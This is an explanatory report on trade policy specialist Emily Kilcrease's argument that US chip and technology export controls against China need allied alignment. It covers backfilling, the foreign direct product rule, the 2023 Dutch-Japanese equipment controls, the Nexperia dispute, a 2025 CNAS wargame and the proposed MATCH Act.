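# Emily Kilcrease on coordinating technology controls against China with US allies

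## Who Emily Kilcrease is and how technology controls work

Emily Kilcrease is an American specialist in trade and investment policy. She works at a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where she heads the program on energy, economics and security. She writes mainly about how the United States uses economic rules for national security, above all toward China.

She came to the subject as a civil servant. According to her CNAS staff biography, *Emily Kilcrease*, she started at the Department of the Interior, working on trade and environment policy. She then oversaw the Commerce Department's work on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in US businesses for security risks. Next, she was a director for international trade, investment and development at the National Security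 Council, the White House's foreign policy staff. Her last government job was at the Office of the US Trade Representative, where she coordinated foreign investment policy as a deputy assistant trade representative. She was that office's senior career official on CFIUS and took a lead role in drafting new CFIUS regulations for deals involving critical technology and sensitive personal data. She also helped negotiate and enforce the Phase One trade agreement with China.

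In *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*, her 2024 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Kilcrease argued that US limits on technology and investment flowing to China work best when other supplier countries adopt them too, and that limits on US firms alone lose force over time. She therefore wants Washington to put more diplomacy, money and staff into persuading allies to adopt similar limits, and has proposed joint arrangements for export controls and investment rules. These views are her own, as CNAS takes no institutional positions, and her colleagues there publish their own views on chips and China.

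### Export controls

An export control is a government rule that forbids, or requires a license for, the sale or transfer of specified goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. Most of the controls discussed here cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government act with other countries or alone. A control is unilateral when one country imposes it without matching rules in other supplier countries. Allied alignment means that supplier countries adopt equivalent controls under their own laws.

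US export controls take three forms, which Kilcrease described in *Challenging China's Trade Practices* (2022), her testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China. List-based controls depend on what is being exported. The government publishes technical specifications, and exporters need a license to send anything that meets them, such as an AI chip above a set level of performance, to certain destinations. She thinks this form suits items that are inherently dual-use and have not yet spread around the world, since a control on something every country already makes will not keep it from anyone.

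End-use controls depend on how an item will be used. Even if a component is too ordinary to list, the exporter needs permission if it is going to the Chinese military. End-user controls depend on who the buyer is, regardless of the item. The best-known example is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that US firms may not freely supply. The department added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to the list in 2019.

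The Huawei listing had a large loophole. Kilcrease recounts in *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), her study of twenty cases of US economic pressure, that US companies realized they could legally keep supplying Huawei with goods from their factories abroad. In 2020 the government closed the loophole with a little-used tool, the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

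The foreign direct product rule covers foreign products based on how they were made. If a company outside the United States uses US equipment or software to build a chipmaking machine, the machine can fall under US control even if it contains no US components. US components inside the machine can also bring a sale of it under US law, but through a separate set of provisions, the de minimis rules.

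Now suppose a factory in Taiwan makes chips on a US machine:

1. The finished chips contain nothing from the United States.
2. A Chinese company on the Entity List orders some of them.
3. US regulations extend the foreign direct product rule to that customer and to chips produced with that kind of US equipment.
4. The Taiwanese factory therefore needs a US license to ship, although neither party to the sale is American.

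The rule would no longer apply to the factory's chips if it switched to Dutch or Japanese machines and used no other US tools or software in the process. That is very hard to do at present because almost every chip factory in the world depends on US tools or design software somewhere. This dependence is why the rule works in semiconductors and, in Kilcrease's view, will not work in industries where US equipment is less common. The United States has several such rules, each written for particular products, customers or destinations. In 2022 it applied new ones to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, exempting countries that had adopted substantially similar controls of their own.

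### Investment rules

Inbound investment screening is government review of foreign investments for security risks. In the United States, this is done by CFIUS, which is chaired by the Treasury secretary. CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal or, if those are not enough, recommend that the president block the deal. In 2022 it handled 286 full notices and 154 short declarations, roughly double the number of cases before Congress widened the committee's powers in 2018.

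Export controls deal with technology that leaves the country or reaches a foreign person, but an investor can also gain inside information about a company or a say in its decisions. Kilcrease gives the example of companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. How well such a company guards against misuse of its systems depends on who governs it, and a foreign investor might influence that without acquiring any controlled item. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of a US business. Its power over smaller stakes is narrower and depends partly on whether the business works with technology on the export control lists. When Kilcrease testified in January 2024, those lists covered AI chips and little else in AI, so a developer that bought its chips from another company could fall outside that part of CFIUS's jurisdiction.

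Outbound investment controls restrict a country's own investors from financing specified technology abroad. Export controls would not stop a US fund from paying for a Chinese company to develop its own version of a chip that US firms may not sell to it, because no US product changes hands. Investors also bring management expertise, which export controls do not cover. Kilcrease gives the example of running a chip factory at a profit, which requires managing complicated supply chains, keeping skilled workers and finding a commercial strategy. In 2022 she described a targeted outbound control as a "fourth prong" alongside the list-based, end-use and end-user controls. The United States has since created powers to restrict US investment in critical technology sectors in China.

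### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies have coordinated export controls since the start of the Cold War. By January 1950 the United States, Britain, France and six other Western European countries had agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and had set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It later took in most of NATO as well as Japan and Australia. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, describes CoCom as an informal body with no treaty. Members hid its existence until 1953 and never published its lists. They changed the lists only by consensus, and each government then wrote the controls into its own law. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell the most sensitive goods, so each member had a veto. The United States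 used its veto more than any other member, and its partners noticed that it also asked for the most exceptions.

The European members depended more on trade and generally wanted shorter lists. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet pipeline, but many of their governments ordered them not to comply, and Washington eventually gave way. Later in the decade Toshiba of Japan and a Norwegian company, Kongsberg, sold submarine technology to the Soviets in breach of CoCom's controls, and members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with a sledgehammer in front of the Capitol. Kilcrease concludes that coordination was essential once several countries could supply the same technology, but that CoCom never found a way to handle controls on which its members disagreed.

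CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Two years later, they and other countries, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods to control. China is not a member. Wassenaar is an awkward tool for a policy aimed at China because compliance is voluntary, the lists don't target any particular country, and no member can veto another's sales.

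Wassenaar still matters a good deal to US allies because their own laws rely on it. Kilcrease told the Senate that most of them had legal authority only for controls agreed in the multilateral bodies and no easy way to impose others. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes somewhat broader authority. It found that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, but that they can generally introduce some controls on advanced chips.

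### From chipmaking machines to AI systems

Today's most contested controls concern the hardware behind artificial intelligence. Developers train and run large AI systems on many specialized chips, whose computing power is usually called compute. In *AI American Dream*, testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith expects compute to be the decisive factor in AI competition between the United States and China, ahead of talent, capital, energy and data. China is strong in several of the other factors, but the United States and its allies have a substantial lead in compute. They share that lead because no single country holds every step of production.

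The chip supply chain starts with manufacturing equipment, most of it made by US, Dutch and Japanese firms. The hardest to copy are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chips require. Older immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, can still make some advanced chips. China owns several hundred DUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) concluded that they could almost certainly print millions of high-end chips this year, for Huawei to package into AI processors.

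The next step is design, where Nvidia, a US company, leads in AI chips. US firms also dominate the software that engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits. Nvidia's designs then go to a factory. Kilcrease says only Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) can make the most advanced AI chips. The finished chips go into data centers, whose owners use the computing power themselves or rent it out over the internet. The chain ends with AI developers. Many of the leading ones are American, but China also has capable developers, including DeepSeek, which in 2025 released a model that seemed comparable to those of the leading US labs. DeepSeek had relied partly on powerful US chips, some of which it got through gaps in US rules.

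A government can intervene at any of these points, and the choice affects how long a control lasts. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a smuggled shipment is of limited use, while a country that can make its own chips can keep replacing them. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) concludes from this that lasting leverage comes from controlling the equipment used to make chips. The commentary is from Kilcrease's think tank and is not a statement of her own views.

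### The controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule restricting exports to China of advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. The rule also required licenses for other items bound for supercomputers or semiconductor production in China, and it extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips made abroad. It limited what US citizens and other "US persons" could do to support production at certain Chinese chip factories. The equipment restrictions took effect the same day. Those on US persons followed on October 12 and those on chips and supercomputers on October 21, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls on Advanced* (2022).

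Earlier dual-use controls had tried to keep sensitive goods from military buyers while allowing civilian trade. This rule set a threshold for technical performance and applied it to every user in China. The official reason was China's policy of military-civil fusion, which merges civilian and military industry and makes it hard to tell who the final user will be. Kilcrease saw a stark implication in the rule, that the United States was treating China's progress in these fields as a security risk in itself, whatever the use.

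Washington has changed the rules repeatedly since. In December 2024 it added sweeping controls on China's ability to make advanced chips. In January 2026 it loosened its chip policy, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explained that the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip but is well ahead of what China can get at home. Washington has tightened other controls. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, discusses a new Commerce Department regulation on China's use of advanced computing power over the internet. The government has also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

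The 2022 rule immediately affected allied companies. Taiwanese and Korean firms owned chip factories in China that depended on US equipment, and they nearly had to shut them before Washington granted exemptions. The United States could rely on its own law to control advanced chips made outside China, because TSMC and its competitors could make almost nothing without US tools.

The controls on equipment had taken away part of US toolmakers' Chinese business, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still sell China much of what they made. After lobbying by the first Trump administration, the Dutch government had blocked exports of EUV machines to China, but not of the older DUV machines. A Chinese factory that could no longer buy from an American supplier might still find a substitute in Japan or the Netherlands. When foreign firms make the sales that a control has forbidden to US firms, it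 is called backfilling. Washington pressed the two governments to adopt controls of their own and threatened, openly or by implication, to extend US rules to their companies. Both governments adopted controls in 2023.

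## Why she thinks controls by the United States alone lose force

Backfilling is at the center of Kilcrease's case for working with allies. She made that case to the Senate in January 2024, and a year earlier in two articles about the October 2022 chip rules. She wrote *The Illusion of Controls* for Foreign Affairs with Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a scholar of international investment, and *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) on her own for the security website War on the Rocks. The argument has four steps:

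1. Foreign companies already make substitutes for the controlled US product, or could develop them.
2. Once US companies cannot sell to China, foreign competitors have a strong commercial reason to take over the business.
3. US companies lose revenue that would have helped them stay ahead.
4. China gets most of what it wanted anyway, so the control does little to slow it down.

Kilcrease told the senators that the United States then has "the worst of both worlds," because its companies lose sales and China's own technology develops much as before.

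In Foreign Affairs, she and Bauerle Danzman argued that countries cannot easily turn mutual dependence into a weapon, especially in supply chains. They were responding to a popular interpretation of the 2022 rules, that the United States can use its dominance in certain chip software and equipment to hold China back, much as it uses the dollar to shut people and governments out of the financial system.

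According to the article's subtitle, unilateral attempts to contain China's technology ambitions would fail. Kilcrease's testimony is milder. She accepts that unilateral controls can work in the short term and that the United States may sometimes have to act first to get its allies to act, but she claims that such controls lose force over time. This claim is hard to disprove because she gives no date by which a unilateral control should have stopped working.

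Much of this is also official US policy. The Export Control Reform Act states that multilateral controls are the most effective, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) quoted that line to Congress while maintaining that unilateral controls are sometimes necessary. According to Casey, Congress wants coordination to keep buyers from finding the same goods elsewhere and to avoid putting US exporters at a disadvantage. In *The Return of Export Controls*, the economist Chad Bown (2023) expected the chip rules to have an effect but thought global supply chains made US action alone insufficient.

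### A worked example

Suppose Washington bars US companies from selling $100 million of equipment to China, and that every equipment company spends 15% of its revenue on research. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | 20% backfilling | 80% backfilling |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost by US companies | $100 million | $100 million |
| Sales gained by foreign companies | $20 million | $80 million |
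| Equipment China goes without | $80 million | $20 million |
| Research money lost by US companies | $15 million | $15 million |
| Research money gained by foreign companies | $3 million | $12 million |
| US sales lost per $1 of equipment denied to China | $1.25 | $5.00 |

US companies lose the same amount in both cases. Backfilling changes what the United States gets in return and how much stronger its competitors become. A control might start in the left-hand column and move toward the right as foreign companies develop better substitutes, which is the erosion Kilcrease describes.

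If the foreign suppliers' governments adopt the same control, backfilling stops and China goes without the full $100 million. But the suppliers then lose $20 million or $80 million in sales. Washington therefore needs allied governments' cooperation most when their companies would gain the most from backfilling.

The example leaves out the possibility that Chinese companies may develop their own substitutes, which allied alignment does not prevent. It also leaves out that dollar values can mislead, because a factory may be unable to run without one machine that nobody else makes, even if it has replaced all the others.

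### Satellites and machine tools

Kilcrease calls satellite technology a classic case. The United States restricted exports of the technology to China, but Europe did not adopt similar controls, and European companies helped China advance. She discusses this in two sentences of her testimony, citing Hugo Meijer's book *Trading with the Enemy* (2016) and a 2022 study by Tim Hwang and Emily Weinstein.

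In her account of the case, foreign suppliers existed, their governments left them free to sell, and they did business with China. She does not give figures for the sales US companies lost or say how far China would have got without European help. The case is therefore good evidence that backfilling happens, but it gives little indication of how much.

CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* blames US controls for driving most American makers of certain machine tools out of business. Washington imposed the very tight controls after a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union such tools for making quieter submarines in the 1980s. The United States came to depend on foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. However, US toolmakers also faced strong Japanese competition in those years.

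### Evidence from chipmaking equipment

Chipmaking equipment allows a closer test of Kilcrease's argument. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of CSIS, reports that the October 2022 rules listed 11 types of advanced equipment for which there was no foreign substitute. Dutch and Japanese companies had related skills but little reason to develop rival machines, which could have cost them billions or tens of billions of dollars for a small and unprofitable share of the market.

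The rules threatened to change that calculation by removing US competitors from the large Chinese market. Allen and Benson thought China would probably need decades to replace the US equipment by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Even if no substitute exists when a control begins, the control can help create one that makes it ineffective.

The risk varies by type of machine. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024) identified four types of equipment in which US companies could lose business: machines that deposit thin films on silicon, machines that etch patterns into it, inspection tools and testing tools. For one advanced deposition method, the Dutch company ASM has over half the market and several Japanese companies also compete, so a Chinese factory that cannot buy the US version has other possible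 suppliers. A US company and an Israeli company dominate one branch of inspection tools, so a control on the US company could shift much of the market to the Israeli one.

Some of these market shares date from 2020, before the controls, so they indicate who could replace US suppliers but not who did. Reinsch and colleagues argue that Chinese factories have been replacing US machines one for one, and that suppliers from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Israel and South Korea have won new customers in China. They also think Chinese buyers avoid unrestricted US machines for fear of future rules. If so, US companies could lose more sales than Washington forbids. Two US toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the study and have a commercial interest in its advice to limit further unilateral controls.

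Allen's later figures, in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), look quite different. The combined China revenue of the three largest US toolmakers grew faster than their revenue in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is partly an estimate. ASML and the two leading Japanese companies also did better in China than elsewhere. In 2023, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 3.2% of the world's equipment and 9.6% of what customers in China bought, though another estimate of their share in China was 15%. Almost all their machines were for older kinds of chips.

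So the big US toolmakers had not lost their Chinese business overall. This counts against a simple version of Kilcrease's third step, but it does not rule out backfilling. Allen thinks Chinese factories were stockpiling machines ahead of stricter rules, which would have raised every supplier's sales for a while. US companies could also still sell China equipment for older chips, and total revenue combines those sales with the ones the controls affected. A proper test would compare what China bought from US and foreign suppliers before and after the rules, for each controlled type of machine. Even that test would be limited, because backfilling had little time to develop before the Netherlands and Japan added their own equipment controls in 2023.

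According to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, the equipment controls have significantly set back China's production of AI chips. But that setback is the combined result of US and allied rules. Kilcrease would expect controls to work better with allied support, so the setback doesn't show whether US rules would have stayed effective on their own.

### Whether US legal reach can replace allied consent

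The main objection to Kilcrease's argument is that Washington does not need its allies to agree. If a Dutch company used US technology to make a machine and tried to sell it to China in place of a restricted American one, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to block the sale. In the worked example, this kind of backfilling would fall toward zero without any change in Dutch law.

Courts seem unlikely to block the rule. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, traces the rule to 1959 and finds its recent expansion increasingly in tension with US and international law. But it concludes that companies are unlikely to challenge the rule successfully.

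Allen's work supports part of the objection. He and Benson judged that the United States was strong enough in 2022 to reshape China's chip industry by itself in the short term. It had good reason not to wait, since Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could. Moving first also showed allies that Washington would bear the costs it was asking them to accept. Allen and Benson still called this a gamble that could have "backfired disastrously" if Japan and the Netherlands had filled the gap. They agree with Kilcrease that the United States needs allies in the long run.

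In his 2024 study, Allen went further and warned against controls that apply only to goods leaving the United States. He found that US toolmakers' equipment sales to China and exports of such equipment from US soil were nearly equal in 2016, but by 2024 sales were 3.1 times exports, because companies were shipping more from factories abroad. People in the industry told him that much of the shift began as a legal way around the controls. Allen concluded that strict use of the foreign direct product rule, or of the limits on US persons, would reduce the incentive to move production overseas. He thought half measures had nearly all the drawbacks of tough controls and few of the benefits.

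Kilcrease's main objection to US rules that bind foreign companies is that they can strain alliances. In her War on the Rocks article, she wrote that partners can see such rules as coercion or bullying. European governments already resented US sanctions that deterred their companies from deals legal under European law, especially after Washington left the Iran nuclear agreement. That resentment helped lead the European Union to create its own instrument against economic coercion. Kilcrease thinks the worst outcome would be for Washington to fail to reach agreement with its allies and then extend its rules to foreign toolmakers.

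She would keep the extraterritorial rules to encourage other countries to adopt similar controls. Countries that did so would get an exemption from the rules, as 37 did for the Russia controls in 2022. Their own laws would then make the US rules redundant, and their officials would help enforce the controls. She also warned that Washington has much less to withhold in biotechnology and quantum computing than in chips.

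The objection is persuasive as long as toolmakers need US technology, but the rule gives them a reason to try to do without it. Reinsch and colleagues report that foreign companies selling to China now have an incentive to avoid US technology where they can. Allen says some Chinese customers require suppliers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States. In 2019, the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to reduce its dependence on US technology. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers were working on the campaign full time before any significant US controls applied to the company.

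Allen doubts that a softer US policy would change China's course, since by 2015 Beijing had set targets for replacing foreign chip equipment. This is a fair point about Chinese companies, but less so about Dutch and Japanese ones. If those companies remove US technology from their products, the foreign direct product rule may no longer cover the products, but Dutch or Japanese export controls still would. Allied consent therefore helps protect against the loss of US chokepoints.

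### Nexperia

Unilateral rules can also harm allies in ways unrelated to backfilling. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan 2026) describes how the company got caught between Washington and Beijing. The United States put Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, including Nexperia.

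The Dutch government then used emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia products from its territory, where more than 70% of the company's chips are assembled, tested or packaged. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories might have to close. The pressure eased after a US-China truce that included a one-year delay of the ownership rule.

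Dutch officials denied acting because of US pressure, but court documents show that they had told Nexperia it might get an exemption from the US restrictions if it removed its Chinese chief executive. The Dutch takeover also contributed to the crisis, and ECFR's *When the chips are down* warned that it risked producing the result the government wanted to avoid. Still, European carmakers faced shortages in a dispute that a US rule had helped start, and the US later made its concession in a bargain with Beijing.

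### The 2025 trade wargame

Allies also have to consider whether the United States will stick to its own policy. Kilcrease explored this in a one-day wargame at CNAS on March 17, 2025. *Game Over?* (Kilcrease and Gertz 2025) describes the game, which was mainly about how other governments would respond to high US tariffs. The players included former senior trade officials from the United States and abroad, economists, military and regional experts, and former members of the Trump administration. They formed five teams: the United States, China, Europe, North America (Canada and Mexico) and the rest of the world.

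The game had three turns, set in April 2025, October 2025 and October 2026. CNAS staff ran it and, playing President Trump, could overrule the US team. In the first two turns they raised US tariffs steeply, and the teams could retaliate, negotiate or make deals with one another. The Europe and North America teams chose to negotiate and offered to cooperate against China, including through stricter investment screening and sanctions.

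Midway through the game, the staff, playing Trump, announced that the president would seek a "big, beautiful deal" with China. The US team had to pause or withdraw its toughest measures. The other teams stopped work on theirs until they knew what Trump wanted. Some measures against China survived in the final agreements, but in a much weaker form.

Kilcrease later said the other countries "froze" on de-risking, or reducing risky economic ties with China. "No country team really wanted to think seriously about de-risking from China" once Washington had stopped pushing for it, she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk*. She added that it was an open question how far this would carry over to the real world.

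A wargame can show how experienced people reason when they have to make decisions and live with the results, but not how likely an outcome is. Kilcrease and Gertz warn against treating the result of this one as a prediction. CNAS ran it once, with the same players throughout, and there was no second run in which Trump kept up the pressure on China for comparison. Kilcrease herself played Trump, according to *Want to Play a Game?* (2025), a New York Times report on the event. The teams were discussing economic policy toward China in general, and a government with its own security reasons for a chip control might not drop it so quickly.

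The game also gives some evidence against her criticism of coercion. Before the announcement, heavy tariffs had brought the Europe and North America teams closer to the United States on China. Most countries on the rest-of-the-world team rejected the harshest requests, such as expelling China from the World Trade Organization, but the pressure seemed to work on close allies while they believed that Washington would keep its side of a deal.

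When Kilcrease discussed the results in the summer of 2025, the Trump administration had already announced plans to relax controls on Nvidia's H20 chip as part of a trade agreement with China. The United States had spent years asking Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own chip equipment, and she thought they would now have to consider how long the US position would last.

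## The Netherlands and Japan: what was agreed and what was left out

The Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with Washington in late January 2023, less than four months after Washington announced its own chip rules. None of the three governments published the terms, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, by Allen and Benson, reports that some officials avoided the word "deal" because details were still open.

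People who knew the terms confirmed two of them to CSIS: the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China, and they would keep their companies from selling China substitutes for the US equipment it could no longer buy. Blocking substitutes protected controls that Washington already had. The lithography restrictions added to those controls, since Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019.

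Washington probably wanted its partners to follow the structure of its own rules, which bar Chinese-owned factories from buying machines that are useful only for advanced chips. The factories can buy machines that also make older chips, as long as the factory receiving them does not make advanced ones. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips. Its factories for 14-nanometer chips could get neither kind of machine from the United States, while its factories for older 28-nanometer chips could still buy the general-purpose kind. The restriction on general-purpose machines is hard to enforce because officials have to know what each factory is making.

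### The national rules

Japan's rules took effect on July 23, 2023, and cover 23 types of equipment used in cleaning, film deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and testing. The Dutch rules followed on September 1 and cover the newer DUV immersion machines, along with some deposition equipment.

Neither country named China in its rules. Japan requires a license for all destinations but has simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries and territories, and China is not one of them. The Netherlands requires a license for exports outside the European Union. In both cases, the effect on China depends on how officials decide license applications, which outsiders cannot easily see. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government could switch from judging applications case by case to normally refusing them without publishing the change.

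Lithography was the hardest place to draw a line, because several generations of machines are still on sale.

| Type of machine | In commercial use since | Dutch controls on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | Late 2010s | No licenses since 2019 |
| DUV immersion | Mid-2000s | Newer models from 2023, two older models from 2024 |
| DUV dry, argon fluoride | Late 1990s | Outside the 2023 rules |
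| DUV dry, krypton fluoride | Late 1980s | Outside the 2023 rules |
| I-line | Mid-1980s | Outside the 2023 rules |

A US commission on AI had recommended in 2021 that the three countries normally refuse to sell China either EUV or immersion machines. CSIS expected the understanding to follow that recommendation. But the Dutch rules of 2023 covered immersion machines only if they aligned one exposure with the next precisely enough, which left out two of ASML's older models, the 1970i and 1980i.

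In October 2023 the United States extended its own licensing requirements to sales of the two models to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own license requirement for them, so ASML now applies to The Hague instead of Washington. This is a small example of the United States applying its jurisdiction first and an ally aligning afterward, although the two governments were already working together.

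### Kilcrease's assessment in 2023 and 2025

Kilcrease published her War on the Rocks article on January 6, 2023, about three weeks before the understanding. She called the October 2022 rules a "risky gamble" that no other country had joined. Washington was betting that damaging China's capabilities now was worth more than keeping the threat of a cutoff as leverage for later.

The gamble also assumed that China could not recover by developing equivalent technology, and Kilcrease was confident of that only in the short term. She advised aligning controls with other producer countries, starting with the most important chokepoints and the products most at risk of backfilling.

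The two known terms of the understanding closely match those priorities. One covered lithography, the strongest chokepoint outside US control, and the other dealt directly with backfilling. The governments were already negotiating, so the match does not mean that her article influenced the outcome.

In *Choking on Export Controls?*, a July 2025 interview with War on the Rocks, she revisited the article and judged the alignment a political success. Three countries had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the multilateral regimes, to deal with a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, extensive technical consultations and a clear national security case. The Biden administration had also built goodwill by working closely with Europe and Japan on sanctions and export controls against Russia. She admitted that goodwill is hard to measure but thought it had mattered.

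Her list is plausible, but one negotiation cannot show which item was decisive. CSIS puts more weight on two other factors, that Washington respected its partners' wish for secrecy and that it chose to bear costs first. The Netherlands and Japan also faced a background threat that the US would extend its rules to their firms.

Kilcrease nevertheless called the agreement a "single tactical victory" in a broader strategic context. She said Japan and the Netherlands had never matched every part of the US controls.

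### Gaps in the allied rules

The gap Kilcrease named is that Japan and the Netherlands did not match the US limits on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories. These factories depend on engineers to install and adjust machines and find out why chips are failing. A Chinese company that loses its American engineers can try to hire Dutch or Japanese ones, a form of backfilling that does not appear in equipment sales.

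Older lithography machines are another gap. A factory can expose the same layer several times on a DUV immersion machine to print finer patterns than one pass allows. This is slower and more expensive, and small alignment errors spoil more chips, but a state-supported company can tolerate that. The Dutch license requirement of 2024 narrowed the gap but did not close it. In April 2026, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie wrote in a CNAS commentary that older machines capable of producing AI chips were still available to Chinese buyers from allied firms.

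Chinese companies also had plenty of time to buy, because the Dutch rules started seven months after the January understanding and ASML had licenses to ship some restricted models until the end of 2023. ASML's annual sales to China rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to €7 billion in 2023 and €10 billion in 2024. These totals include equipment for older chips, whose production China was also expanding, so not all of the sales were stockpiling of restricted machines. China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, ASML expects the country to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

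A ban on new sales does not affect machines already in Chinese factories. These machines need spare parts, software updates and regular maintenance, which ASML and other companies have continued to provide. Experts cited by Egan and Nie think China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without this help. Servicing therefore became more important as China bought more machines, and restricting it is one of the few ways left to limit what those machines can produce.

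Sources disagree about how many advanced chips China can produce. The American Enterprise Institute puts 2026 output at millions of high-end chips from several hundred DUV machines, which suggests that the gaps in the controls have had serious consequences. Egan and Nie write that China still cannot make advanced chips at scale, despite tens of billions of dollars in state investment. The two judgments are partly about different things, because a machine can print far more chips than a factory can sell. Some chips will not work, and repeated exposures on older equipment increase the waste. Egan and Nie do not assume, however, that China's difficulties will last.

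### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on April 2, 2026, to close these gaps. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says Congress was trying to take the lead because the chip controls had not been substantively updated since December 2024. The Biden administration had updated them every year.

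The Trump administration had itself adopted the goal of allied alignment in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and for pressing allies to match US rules instead of selling China what US firms could not. Feith told Congress in June 2026 that these policies had not yet been realized.

As introduced, the bill would ban the sale and servicing of important chipmaking tools to advanced factories in China, including DUV immersion machines and equipment that etches silicon at very low temperatures. Factories in China under US or allied control could continue operating. The bill singles out five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC. A summary from one sponsor's office (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026) describes restrictions on their facilities like those of the Entity List, covering all items subject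 to US export rules as well as servicing and technical support.

The method for bringing allies in would work as follows:

1. The bill becomes law, and allied suppliers have 150 days to align their controls with those of the United States.
2. US officials negotiate with them during that time.
3. If the allies have not made enough progress by the deadline, the Commerce Department must apply the foreign direct product rule to their equipment.
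4. The government can use a national security waiver to allow more time for negotiation.

ASML would struggle to avoid the foreign direct product rule because the company builds light sources for its machines in California. The rule could also affect other countries with an essential part of the supply chain, such as Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines.

Sources describe the trigger differently. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, says allies have 150 days to match US restrictions and that US jurisdiction follows if they do not. The Office of Senator Kim, another sponsor, refers to allies that cannot demonstrate progress by the deadline. Showing progress is much easier than finishing a set of rules, and that test would leave the Commerce Department more room for judgment.

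That difference matters because 150 days, or about five months, is short. In 2023, Japan took almost six months to bring rules into force after agreeing in principle, and the Netherlands took about seven. Under a strict reading of the deadline, both countries would have missed it in the negotiation that Kilcrease counts as a success.

### The dispute over a deadline

Supporters' main argument is close to Kilcrease's account of backfilling. The Office of Senator Ricketts says allied companies are already backfilling US tools and presents the bill as a way to create a level playing field. Saif Khan, a former technology director at the National Security Council, said in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that gaps in the controls risked undermining them in the long term. The opening section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral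 Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as offered in committee that April, describes the technology behind advanced chips as an advantage the United States shares with its allies.

The case for a deadline rests on a coordination problem. Egan and Nie explain that restrictions work only if all suppliers move together, and none wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. Under the threat of US jurisdiction, a country that refused to act would lose its sales anyway, because US law would block them. It might then prefer to write the rules itself and keep control of the licensing, as the Dutch did with the two older ASML models in 2024.

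This works only if allies believe the threat. The waiver and Washington's recent record both give them some reason to doubt it. Egan and Nie acknowledge that allies see an executive branch open to business with China while Congress proposes the opposite. The players in Kilcrease's 2025 wargame put their own measures on hold in response to a similar change of signals.

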